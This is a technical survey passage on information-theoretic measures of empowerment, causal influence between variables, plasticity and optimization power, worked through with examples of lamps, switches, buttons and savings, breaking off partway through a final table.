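Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible action sequences by the number of actions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes this problem but still computes empowerment exactly to compare it with other methods. An agent whose actions are whole sentences has too many possible actions to list even for one step.

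Salge and colleagues describe an early shortcut, "impoverished empowerment", in which the analyst computes empowerment for a few steps, keeps only the action sequences that contribute most, and extends those by a few more steps. The result can be too low, because the best long sequence may begin with a short one that was dropped. If the calculation is otherwise exact, the result can't be too high, since the actor could always have limited itself to the same sequences. Repeating the calculation with more sequences kept shows whether the limit lowered the result.

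Continuous quantities such as position and speed can make the measure infinite. If an agent can move to any point along a metre and nothing disturbs it, it has infinitely many distinguishable results. Researchers therefore add noise to represent imperfect motors or sensors, and the figure depends on how much they add. With random errors of about a centimetre, the agent has roughly 4.6 bits of control. Halving the assumed errors adds about 1 bit, even though the agent is no more capable than before.

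*C-STEP* (2026) shows that when the noise is the same everywhere, its size shifts every state's figure by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It therefore drops the noise term and ranks states by the remainder. This is reasonable for a robot choosing where to go, but the remainder is no longer a count of bits that can be compared across systems.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the noise and simplifies the dynamics. It treats the effects of small actions as proportional to their size, which splits the channel into independent directions, and then shares out a fixed budget of effort among them. The capacity of one direction is

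½ log₂ (1 + g²P/σ²),

where g is how strongly effort moves the outcome, P is the effort spent (as a mean square) and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose a robot has a strong motor with g = 3 and a weak one with g = 1, a total budget of 1 and noise with a variance of 1. Splitting the budget equally gives 1.52 bits. The best split puts 94 percent into the strong motor and gives 1.66 bits. Engineers call the method for finding this split water-filling. The answer is exact for a proportional system, but it can be too high or too low when effects curve or level off, as when a robot runs into a wall. An analyst can check by simulating some larger actions and comparing the results with the proportional model's predictions.

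### Estimating from samples

For continuous systems, Jung and colleagues used a more general method that needs a model giving the probability of each result for each sequence of actions. They drew random results from the model for every sequence, then divided each result's probability under its own sequence by its overall probability. The average logarithm of this ratio for each sequence is an estimate of that sequence's d, and these estimates go into the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as before.

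The number of operations grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five moves, three steps and 100 samples per sequence, one round takes about 1.6 million operations. With six steps, it takes about 24 billion.

The estimate varies with the samples drawn and tends to be too high, because the search picks the action probabilities that happen to look best on those samples. It is therefore not a lower bound. One can check for this error by keeping those probabilities and recomputing the estimate on fresh samples. If the estimate drops noticeably, the first set of samples was too small.

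The error is worse when there is no model and the analyst just counts results. Suppose 16 buttons do nothing, and a display beside them shows a random number up to a billion. Someone who presses each button once will almost certainly see 16 different numbers. An analyst who assumes that each button produced its number would calculate 4 bits of control, when the true figure is 0. The analyst can detect this mistake by shuffling the results among the buttons at random. If the estimate is still 4 bits, it does not measure control.

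Errors in the model also affect the estimate of control. When Jung and colleagues had no model, they learned one from experience, using a statistical method that predicts each result with a margin of error. To look several steps ahead, they treated the average prediction for each step as certain and predicted the next step from it. They acknowledge that this understates the uncertainty, but they judged the effect negligible over the three to five steps they used. Over longer spans, it would usually make the estimate too high, because the results of different actions would look easier to tell apart than they are. Comparing the predicted spread of results with the actual spread after the same number of steps would reveal the problem.

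Kobayashi (2026) also uses learned models in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the final state from the starting state alone. The difference between their predictions at the last step approximates the information from the whole sequence. Kobayashi notes that this is exact only for a single step.

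Over several steps, the shortcut can credit the actor with the effects of chance. Suppose a coin lands at random at the first step and stays as it landed, whatever the agent does. Its final position is predictable from the state just before the end but not from the starting state, so even with perfect models the shortcut gives 1 bit of empowerment when the true value is zero. Kobayashi also warns that errors in the models can draw an agent towards states where its actions increase uncertainty. That may help the agent explore, which is Kobayashi's purpose, but it makes the number less reliable as a measure of control.

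### Guessing the action from its result

If actions have distinguishable results, an observer should be able to work out the action from the result. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an estimate that needs no model of the environment. They trained a neural network to guess the action sequence from the starting and final states. If q(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a after result s, then

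I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s),

where the average runs over what actually happened. This is called a variational lower bound. The two sides are equal only when the network's probabilities are exactly right, and the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the network's.

For the single lever with q = 0.4, the entropy of the action is 0.971 bits. If the lever moves, the actor must have pulled it. If it stays still, there is a 25 percent chance that the actor pulled it. An observer who knows this gets the true figure, 0.322 bits. An observer who puts that chance at 50 percent gets 0.971 − 0.8 = 0.171 bits. An observer who always gives 50 percent, even after seeing the lever move, gets −0.029 bits. The actor has the same control in each case, so the lower figures come only from the observer's worse guesses.

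The figure can also be too low because the search hasn't found the best way of choosing actions, or has considered only some of the rules an actor could follow. All of these errors lower the figure, so a high one on fresh trials is good evidence that the actor has at least that much control, while a low one may just mean that the training went badly. Longer training, a larger network or a different starting point will often raise a figure that is too low, but if none does, that doesn't prove that the actor lacks control.

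The guarantee can also fail if the network is scored on trials it has memorised. With the 16 dead buttons, such a network could identify the right button every time, and the formula would give 4 bits. On new trials, the figure would fall to zero or below. Mohamed and Rezende also train a second network to estimate the bound for any state without repeating the whole calculation. Its estimates can be too high or too low, so they are not themselves lower bounds.

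Gregor and colleagues extended the method to actors that react. Their agent picks one of several options, each with its own rule for reacting, and a network predicts the option from the final state. One test allowed only 30 options, so the figure could not exceed log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, even if more options would have raised it.

They also found a reason such estimates can get stuck. When the agent reaches somewhere new, the network hasn't yet learned which option leads there, so it predicts badly. The agent gets a low score and learns to stay away, so it never discovers some of the control it could have. To address this, they developed a second algorithm that predicts individual actions instead of options.

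One test of the algorithm used a system where the answer was known. The agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, but the handwritten example of each digit was chosen at random. There were billions of possible pairs of pictures, but only 100 pairs of digits. After training, the estimate was equivalent to 99.5 states, or 6.64 bits, so the algorithm had learned to ignore the handwriting.

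### Picking the action out of a line-up

Contrastive estimates make the guessing easier. Instead of assigning a probability to every possible action, a network sees one result and K candidate actions, one of which produced it. The network gives each candidate a positive score, and the estimate is

log₂ K + average of log₂ (score of the true action / sum of all K scores).

A network gets 0 bits if it can't distinguish the candidates and so scores them equally, and close to log₂ K bits if it always puts nearly all its weight on the true action. This method suits actions such as long texts or movements, where comparing a few candidates is much easier than giving a probability to every possibility.

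This estimate is also a lower bound, on average over fresh trials, but it can't exceed log₂ K. Suppose an actor can bring about 1,024 distinct results, which is 10 bits. With K = 64 candidates, the estimate can't exceed 6 bits, however good the network is, and with 256 it can't exceed 8. An estimate that sits just below log₂ K and rises when K increases is a sign that this limit is holding it down.

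The wrong candidates must be actions that the actor might equally have taken from the same starting state. Suppose a robot uses one set of movements in the kitchen and another in the hall, and stays in whichever room it starts in. If the wrong candidates come from both rooms, the network can rule out about half of them from the robot's final location alone. That can add up to 1 bit to the estimate, even though the robot has no control over which room it is in. Drawing all the candidates from the room the robot started in removes this error.

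## Measuring how much influence was exercised

Capacity measures how much influence an actor could have. To find out how much it did have, an analyst usually starts with a record of the actor's actions and what happened afterward. The mutual information between actions and outcomes is easy to compute, but it can be high when the actor had no influence and zero when it had a great deal.

### Watching and intervening

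Mutual information is the same in both directions, and a common cause can produce it, as when a resident flips a disconnected switch at dusk. A common cause can also exaggerate real influence. Suppose a lamp responds to both a switch and a light sensor. When the two agree, the lamp follows them, and when they disagree, it comes on half the time. The resident always puts the switch up when it gets dark and down when it gets light, so the switch and the sensor never disagree. In a log of random moments, half by day and half by night, the lamp always matches the switch, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

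Now suppose someone sets the switch by tossing a coin, regardless of the time of day. The switch agrees with the sensor half the time, and the lamp then matches it. The rest of the time, the lamp matches it only by chance, so overall they match three times in four. The mutual information falls to 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

Setting a variable from outside in this way is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes p(y|do(x)) for the probability of y when someone sets X to x. This can differ from p(y|x), the probability of y when X happens to be x. Here, the lamp is on with probability 1 when the resident put the switch up, but with probability 0.75 when a coin toss put it up.

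*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) compares this to tracing a river's water by adding a dye that doesn't normally occur in it. Random changes to the switch serve as the dye, because nothing else in the system could have produced them. The comparison is imperfect because flows of information, unlike flows of water, aren't additive.

### Using the order of events

Researchers often can't intervene, because the events are over or the experiment would be harmful, so they have tried to infer the direction of influence from timing.

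Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), proposed transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = I(past of X; present of Y | past of Y).

Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how many bits X's history adds to a prediction of Y's next value when Y's own history is already known. Unlike mutual information, it can be larger in one direction than in the other.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain in which each unit affected only the next one. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a repeating pattern. Neighbouring units then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because no new information was passing between them. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling stayed at about zero at every strength.

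Schreiber also applied transfer entropy to the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with apnea. Time-delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. This fitted the observation that the patient's bursts of breathing seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber cautioned that both signals could instead be responding to a common trigger, which the order of events doesn't rule out.

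Directed information extends the idea to a whole exchange. James Massey defined it in 1990, drawing on earlier work by Hans Marko. For two sequences of n steps, it is

I(Xⁿ→Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. According to Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, Massey showed that the maximum of this quantity per step is an upper limit on the capacity of a channel with feedback. They also describe how Marko applied his theory to the actions of two monkeys. In one pattern, which he called "dictator" behaviour, one animal was harder to predict than the other and also had more influence on it.

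Suppose Ana tosses a coin on Monday to decide whether to light her lamp. Ben then copies her with his own lamp, but has a one in ten chance of getting it wrong. On Tuesday, Ana copies what Ben did on Monday without error, and Ben copies her again with the same chance of error.

On Monday, 0.531 bits pass from Ana to Ben, as with the loose switch. On Tuesday, 0 bits pass from Ana to Ben, because her lamp only repeats his Monday setting and the calculation treats his past as known. From Ben to Ana, the figure is 0.469 bits, the uncertainty that someone who knew only Ana's Monday setting would have about what she copied on Tuesday. The two directions add up to 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between the two records. Massey and a co-author later proved that this holds for any two sequences, provided that the return direction counts only earlier steps.

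The zero on Tuesday is odd, since Ben copied Ana on both days. If someone had changed her lamp before he looked at it, his would probably have changed too.

### When two people copy each other

Ay and Polani constructed a starker case. Suppose that every evening Ana and Ben each set their lamp the way the other's was the evening before. A coin toss decides which lamp starts on, and the other starts off. Both lamps then alternate between on and off. Ben's own history is enough to predict his next setting, so Ana's history adds nothing and the transfer entropy from Ana to Ben is 0.

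Now suppose that they ignore each other, and each reverses their own lamp every evening. The record would be the same. A calculation that uses only the record therefore cannot distinguish two people who copy each other from two who have no contact after the first evening.

An intervention distinguishes them immediately. If someone changes Ana's lamp tonight, Ben's lamp changes tomorrow in the first case but not in the second. Ay and Polani use this difference to define information flow:

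I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log₂ [p(y|do(x)) / p*(y)],

where p*(y) is the average of p(y|do(x)) over the values of X. This is ordinary mutual information, except that someone sets X from outside, as often to each value as it normally occurs. The information flow from Ana's lamp to Ben's next setting is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 bits if they don't.

The definition also allows the analyst to hold other variables fixed. In the example with the switch and the sensor, the information flow from switch to lamp is 0.189 bits if the sensor varies as usual. If someone fixes the sensor in its "dark" state, the lamp always comes on when the switch is up and comes on half the time when the switch is down. The flow rises to 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, the figure that Ay and Polani give for a system with the same structure. Blocking the sensor's influence on the lamp has increased the flow from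 the switch, so information flow doesn't behave like water flowing into a tank through separate pipes.

The hall lamp with a switch at each end is an extreme case. It is on when the switches are in different positions, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). If Ana and Ben each toss a coin to set their switches, knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both is enough to tell. The information flow from Ana's switch to the lamp is 0 bits if Ben's switch varies and 1 bit if someone holds Ben's switch still.

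Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues object to both choices in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). An influence can be hidden by letting the other cause vary, as in the hall, but also by holding it fixed if the actor responds to it. If someone fixed the daylight, the resident's switch would never move, and the flow from switch to lamp would be 0. The same happens when Ana and Ben copy each other and someone fixes every past setting of Ben's lamp, because that also fixes Ana's and leaves no variation for Ben to copy.

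### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues started from a diagram of causes, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects directly, and listed what they wanted from a measure of an arrow's strength:

- If an arrow has zero strength, a diagram without it must still be consistent with the data.
- If X is the only cause of Y and they have no common cause, the strength is their mutual information.
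- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes, and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
- The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

They showed that transfer entropy, directed information and information flow each fail at least one of these requirements, but didn't claim that every reasonable measure must meet them.

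Their own measure treats each arrow as a wire. To find the strength of the arrow from X to Y, one cuts the wire and feeds the end leading into Y random values of X, drawn with their usual frequencies. The strength is the KL divergence of the system's original probability distribution from its distribution after the cut.

With the switch and the sensor, the loose end receives "up" at random half the time. At night the lamp comes on 75 percent of the time instead of always. The divergence is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and the daytime figure is the same. The causal strength is therefore 0.415 bits, compared with 1 bit of mutual information in the log.

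The researchers give the example of a vaccine that works less well in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving the same number of doses to people at random. The causal strength is how far the pattern of infections under people's own choices diverges from the pattern under random allocation.

When the causes are independent, the causal strength equals the mutual information between X and Y given the other causes. When the causes are dependent, a second term adds the influence that this conditional mutual information misses. In the lamp example, the conditional mutual information is 0 because knowing the sensor's state is enough to know the switch's, so all 0.415 bits come from the second term.

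But to calculate that term, the analyst has to know what the lamp does when the switch and the sensor disagree, which never happens in the log. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone can't establish such facts, even for someone who knows the correct diagram. They also assume that the diagram includes every common cause. The measure defines the influence precisely, but calculating it still requires an experiment or a good understanding of the mechanism.

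The measures give the following figures, in bits, for the two test cases:

| Measure | XOR: Ana's switch to the hall lamp | Mutual copying: Ana's lamp to Ben's next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy | 0, or 1 given Ben's switch | 0 |
| Directed information, per step | 0, or 1 given Ben's switch | 0 after the start |
| Information flow | 0, or 1 with Ben's switch held still | 1 |
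| Causal strength | 1 | 1 |

One-way copying is easier to measure. If Ana tosses a coin every evening and Ben copies the result, every measure in the table gives 1 bit from Ana to Ben.

Only causal strength detects the influence in both columns without requiring the analyst to make another choice. But the strengths of individual wires needn't add up to their combined strength. In the hall, Ana's wire and Ben's wire each have a strength of 1 bit, and the strength measured by cutting both together is also 1 bit.

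### Whose bit is it?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy doesn't measure information flow. They define flow from X to Y as information in Y that comes solely from the past of X.

One of their examples works like a push button that switches a lamp between on and off. Suppose someone decides at random each minute whether to press it. The transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit, since anyone who knows whether the lamp was on before can tell from its new state whether the button was pressed. Neither the presses nor the lamp's history helps to predict the new state alone, but the two together determine it. If we start from the presses instead, the lamp's history adds the whole bit. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to neither one by itself.

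Their other example is the XOR of two separate series, as in the hall. Here transfer entropy makes the opposite mistake and gives 0 bits for each switch, even though both affect the lamp. A variant called causation entropy, which also takes the past of the third series as known, gives 1 bit for each. It also correctly gives 0 when one series affects another only through a third. But in the hall it counts the same joint bit twice, once for Ana and once for Ben.

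The trouble comes from conditioning on what is already known, which people often mistake for subtracting it. James and colleagues explain the mistake by dividing the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts: what both sources give (redundant), what only the first gives, what only the second gives, and what they give only in combination (synergistic). Conditioning on the second source removes the redundant part but leaves the synergistic part. In the mutual copying case, all the information is redundant, so conditioning removes it and transfer entropy is 0. In the push button case, all the information is synergistic, so transfer entropy is 1.

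They suggest that the part unique to one source might be a better measure of flow, though researchers had not agreed on how to calculate it. A later proposal, intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves out synergy. According to *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), if it matches ordinary transfer entropy, there was no synergy to confuse the result. But neither test case contains any unique information, so a measure of unique information alone would give 0 even when Ana and Ben do copy each other.

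Counting a joint effect isn't necessarily a defect in a measure of control. The push button gives 1 bit of control to a person who can see the lamp and 0 bits to someone in the next room who can't. James and colleagues are right that the presses alone don't account for that bit, but it still measures how much control the presses give an actor who knows the lamp's state. Voting raises a similar question because the effect of one vote depends on the others.

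James and colleagues do not object to using transfer entropy as a measure of prediction, that is, of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. It can suggest where to look for influence when nobody can run an experiment, but a positive value may come from a common cause, and the value may be zero despite mutual copying or a joint effect. They extend the criticism to directed information, which is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, and conjecture that information flow has the same problem. The hall lamp example supports the conjecture, because information flow assigns Ana the whole bit when Ben's switch is held fixed. Causal strength seems to have the same problem, since it assigns Ana and Ben a full bit each without holding anything fixed.

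### How often to assume each cause occurs

Most effects in a cell have many causes, which raises the related question of how specific each cause is. A cause is specific if its different values lead to different effects. A radio's dial is more specific than its power switch, because the dial selects among many stations and the switch only turns the sound on or off. In 2015, Paul Griffiths and co-authors, following the philosopher James Woodward, measured this specificity by the mutual information between a cause and its effect when someone sets the cause by intervention. As part of a University of Sydney project on biological information, Brett Calcott wrote software for calculations on causal diagrams, and the software's references include Ay and Polani's article.

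The result depends on how often one sets the cause to each value. One can treat all values as equally likely or use the frequencies that occur in nature, and this choice can change which of two causes ranks as more specific. Suppose a gene has four variants, each of which always leads to a different protein, and a chemical signal is either present or absent and always turns a process on or off. If all values are equally likely, the gene has a specificity of 2 bits and the signal has 1 bit. But suppose 97 percent of the population has the same variant and 1 percent has each of the others, while the signal is present half the time. With these natural frequencies, the gene's specificity is 0.242 bits and the signal's is still 1 bit.

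With equal weights, the measure shows how finely someone could control the effect by changing the cause, and the result stays the same when one variant becomes common. But it depends on which variants the analyst lists. Adding four more with distinct effects would raise the gene's figure to 3 bits, even if no living organism carried them. Hoel's effective information has the same problem.

Janzing and colleagues prefer observed frequencies. They distinguish a cause's factual influence, which mutual information measures when there is no common cause, from its potential influence, which channel capacity measures. Capacity can depend heavily on values that rarely or never occur, and an analyst with little data can't estimate the effects of those values well. But with observed frequencies, a cause that never varies gets 0 bits, like the four switches that stay off.

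The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain the differences between existing organisms should use the frequencies in that population, whereas someone looking for a place to intervene should consider values that haven't occurred yet. Exercised influence should be measured with the observed frequencies, because equal weights would include actions the actor never took.

### One influence, two descriptions

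An agent is also open to influence from its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* calls this plasticity and defines it as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed schedule has a plasticity of 0.

The paper treats the agent and its environment as the same kind of object. Each receives signals and responds to them, possibly with some randomness, and the agent's actions are the environment's observations. So the agent's influence on the environment is the same quantity as the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity is the same quantity as the environment's influence on the agent. When Ana and Ben copied each other on Monday and Tuesday, Ana's influence on Ben, which is also his plasticity toward her, was 0.531 bits. Ben's influence on Ana, which is also her plasticity toward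 him, was 0.469 bits.

The paper's example is a poker game between Alice and Bob. With more chips, Alice can choose from more bets, which gives her more potential influence over Bob and gives Bob more he could respond to.

To compare different periods, the researchers extended directed information to measure the effect of any stretch of one sequence on any stretch of the other, given everything that came before those stretches. They proved that the amounts in the two directions still add up to the information the two stretches share, given that earlier history. This shared information can't exceed what either stretch can hold. So for stretches of equal length, an agent's influence and plasticity together can't exceed the number of steps times log₂ of the number of possible actions or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. They conclude that an agent can't maximise both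 at once.

They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever has no effect and a coin toss sets the light. The lever's control increases from room to room until, at the other end, it is complete. Suppose, to simplify, that the mouse sets the lever to on or off equally often, and that in the middle room the lever sets the light half the time and a coin toss sets it otherwise. The mouse's influence on the light is then 0.189 bits per step. The other 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the light don't depend on the mouse, and are the most it could learn from and respond to. Where the lever has no effect, the mouse's influence is 0 bits and the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit. Where the lever has complete control, the influence is 1 bit and no uncertainty remains.

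The limit restricts influence and plasticity only when the two sequences share nearly as much information as they can. Ana and Ben had an upper limit of 2 bits over two days and used only 1. If each had tossed a coin on Monday and copied the other's Monday setting on Tuesday, each would have influenced the other by 1 bit, and influence and plasticity would have gone up for both of them. The limit also applies only to the same two stretches of time, so, as the paper notes, an agent can spend one period mostly learning and another mostly acting.

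If the environment's responses contain no randomness, the definition gives every agent in it a plasticity of 0, a strange consequence that the researchers discuss. A student who learns from every page of a fixed textbook would have no plasticity toward it, because the text could not have been different. If someone picks the textbook at random from several, the student's plasticity can be positive. The researchers suggest that it could help to measure the effect on an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions, because an agent that has forgotten part of the past may find even a fixed environment unpredictable.

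## Measuring how far outcomes were steered toward a goal

How much influence an actor has doesn't depend on what the actor wants. Someone who lights a lamp by mistake can pass as many bits to it as someone who lights it on purpose, so a measure of success has to include a goal.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) defined optimization power as minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The measure requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and an outcome in the best one-millionth scores at least 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky used logarithms because skilled work can achieve results that are extremely rare among the possible outcomes. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play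 as good as Shakespeare's.

The score measures how surprising the result would be if nothing had been steering toward it, so Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that something was steering. That inference fails if the analyst picks the goal after seeing the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2^30, so an analyst who declares that exact sequence to be the goal can always report 30 bits. Yudkowsky checks whether naming a goal makes the events shorter to describe. Naming this one doesn't, because stating the sequence takes 30 bits.

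A commenter on the post pointed out another limit. If anything capable of steering would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that nothing was steering, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### What would have happened anyway

A simple count treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the score depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. If a person who wants light turns on a lamp, the lit lamp is the better of two outcomes and scores 1 bit. If the analyst adds 1,022 worse outcomes, each with a different breakdown in the laws of physics, the lit lamp becomes the best of 1,024 and scores 10 bits.

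Yudkowsky allowed outcomes to have unequal weights, which he described as their probabilities without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) made this baseline explicit as the distribution of outcomes we would expect if the actor did nothing or took some default action. Two bits of optimization power then mean that an outcome at least this good had a one in four chance under the baseline. Impossible outcomes don't affect the score.

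A commenter on the post gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. Others objected that probabilities describe what someone knows, not the world. Someone who fully understood the robot would not be surprised by the tidy room, so the robot's optimization power would seem to vanish as they learned more. But the baseline describes the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change it. Becoming more certain that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score.

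An analyst could also estimate the baseline by experiment, setting up the same messy room many times without the robot. However, estimating a small probability takes many trials. If the room stays untidy in all 100 trials, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a tidy room is below about 3 percent, which supports a score of at least 5 bits.

It may also be unclear what "without the actor" means. Suppose a courier delivers a parcel by taking the only correct route through ten junctions, each with three exits. Compared with someone who picks exits at random, the courier scores 15.8 bits. If the firm would otherwise have sent another courier, who delivers 90 percent of parcels, the score is 0.15 bits. The larger figure measures how well the courier steers, and the smaller one measures how much difference it made to send this courier instead of the other.

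### Two buttons that are equally easy to press

Another participant in the discussion imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Suppose one outcome in a billion is as good as the best possible world, and half of all outcomes are at least as good as getting a taco. Pressing the best-world button then scores 29.9 bits and pressing the taco button scores 1 bit, although both take the same skill.

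Comparing the person with someone who presses one of the buttons at random removes most of the gap. The best possible world then scores 1 bit, because random pressing would produce it half the time. The other 28.9 bits came from having such a button available, which the person did not cause. The taco scores 0 bits for someone who prefers the best possible world and 1 bit for someone who prefers the taco.

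Yudkowsky had suggested a similar change, ranking the plans an actor could follow instead of the outcomes. With two plans to choose from, the score can't exceed 1 bit. But the analyst then has to know what each plan would probably lead to and how much better some outcomes are than others.

The participant who raised the example doubted that a better baseline would solve the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that reflected this would give sensible scores, but constructing it would require working out how hard each goal is, which is what the score was supposed to measure.

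How hard a goal seems also depends on how we search for it. Suppose the task is to write 10 million binary digits so that no two neighbours match. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. If we instead generate programs at random, one binary digit at a time, and some 200-digit program solves the task, success scores at most 200 bits.

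Yudkowsky accepts that his measure doesn't track how impressive people find a result. People treat a solution as probable if they can see it easily, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. They also give credit only once for a program that solves many problems. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, saw the chess computer as a single achievement, however many games it won.

The score also doesn't depend on the number of attempts, which another reader complained about. A person who makes a million random attempts and keeps the best can expect to score about 20 bits, and someone who understands the problem can get the same score on the first try. Wealth can also buy unlikely results. Yudkowsky replied to a comment about wealth that he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not as bits of optimization in any one domain.

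### When a ranking is not enough

Because the score uses only a ranking of outcomes, it can favour the worse of two actions when results are uncertain. Suppose a person wants their savings at the end of the year to be as high as possible on average. If they do nothing, they are equally likely to have £0, £3,000 or £4,000. They could instead choose a guaranteed £3,000, or a gamble with equal chances of £0 and £4,000.

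| Action | Average savings | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain £3,000 | £3,000 | 0.585 bits |
| Do nothing | £2,333 | 0.723 bits |
| Gamble | £2,000 | 0.792 bits |

The scores put the three actions in exactly the wrong order. Doing nothing also scores well above zero, because an outcome gets credit for being better than others even if it happens by luck.

To take account of how much better one outcome is than another, we need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a higher average means a better gamble. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so mattmacdermott tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. He then calculated the share of the baseline's average utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the savings example, £4,000 accounts for 4/7 of that average, which gives 0.807 bits.

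But the result depends on which outcome is worst, even if that outcome can't happen. If we add an impossible loss of £1 million, the score for £4,000 becomes 1.583 bits. According to mattmacdermott, such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low. With the formula in the post, it instead raises the score towards the 1.585 bits that the ranking alone gives, but the objection still holds because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

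Alex Altair, who has worked on similar measures, argues that optimization only involves moving up a ranking. Natural selection, for instance, doesn't compare gambles, and on this view utilities belong to a theory of agents that do. But *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that ranks can't be added up over the steps of a process. One can only pick out a step by its rank, such as the best, the worst or the median, and the choice of rank is arbitrary.

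### Why the search led back to expected utility

In August 2023, a follow-up to mattmacdermott's post listed the properties that a utility-based measure should have:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as in the baseline.
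- An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- If someone picks between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by how likely each is.

Informally, the measure also had to be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't.

The only kind of measure that satisfies all six formal properties is the gain in expected utility over the baseline, expressed in some unit. The averaging property requires each outcome to have its own score and an action's score to be the average of these. The scores must also rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth property then sets the zero at the baseline.

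If we use the full £4,000 range as the unit in the savings example, the certain £3,000 scores 0.167, doing nothing scores 0 and the gamble scores −0.083. The order is now correct, but the figures are not bits and add little to the averages in pounds. The theorem is strong evidence against finding an interesting measure this way, but it doesn't prove that none exists, because a cleverer choice of unit might still yield one.

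Each of the proposals therefore gives something up:

| Proposal | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking score, averaged over outcomes | Continuity, a zero at the baseline, and agreement with expected utility |
| Share of the baseline's utility | The same three, and it depends on impossible outcomes |
| Gain in expected utility divided by the size of the baseline's expected utility, adapted from Altair | The freedom to add a number to all utilities |
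| Least change needed, suggested by Scott Garrabrant | Averaging |

Garrabrant's proposal gives a score in bits that still agrees with expected utility. The score is the smallest KL divergence between the baseline and any distribution that is at least as good as the one the actor achieved. An actor therefore gets no credit for changes that don't serve the goal. If an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its magnitude is the smallest change that would undo the loss.

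Suppose a lamp is on half the time by default, and someone who wants light raises this to 90 percent, for a score of 0.737 bits. If they toss a coin to decide whether to intervene or leave the lamp alone, the lamp is on 70 percent of the time and the score is 0.126 bits, well below the 0.37 bits you would get by averaging the scores for the two options. If they make certain that the lamp is on, the score is infinite because an outcome that happens by default, the lamp being off, now never happens, and this makes the measure awkward for actors that always succeed.

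### Utility as a target distribution

Another way to get from utility to bits is to turn the utilities into probabilities. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed how to do this by treating a goal as a code. Give each outcome x a target probability q(x) proportional to 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. An efficient code for that distribution uses −log₂ q(x) bits to describe x, so better outcomes have shorter descriptions. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities p(x), the average length of a description is

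H(p) + D(p‖q).

The average description length is the entropy of the outcome plus its KL divergence from the target distribution. Raising expected utility by 1 shortens the average description by 1 bit, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing this sum. In Wentworth's example, if the code gives short descriptions to worlds that contain a house, builders shorten the description by turning piles of timber into a house.

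For a lamp with a utility of 2 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the target probabilities are 80 percent and 20 percent:

| Chance that the lamp is on | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence from target | Average description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |
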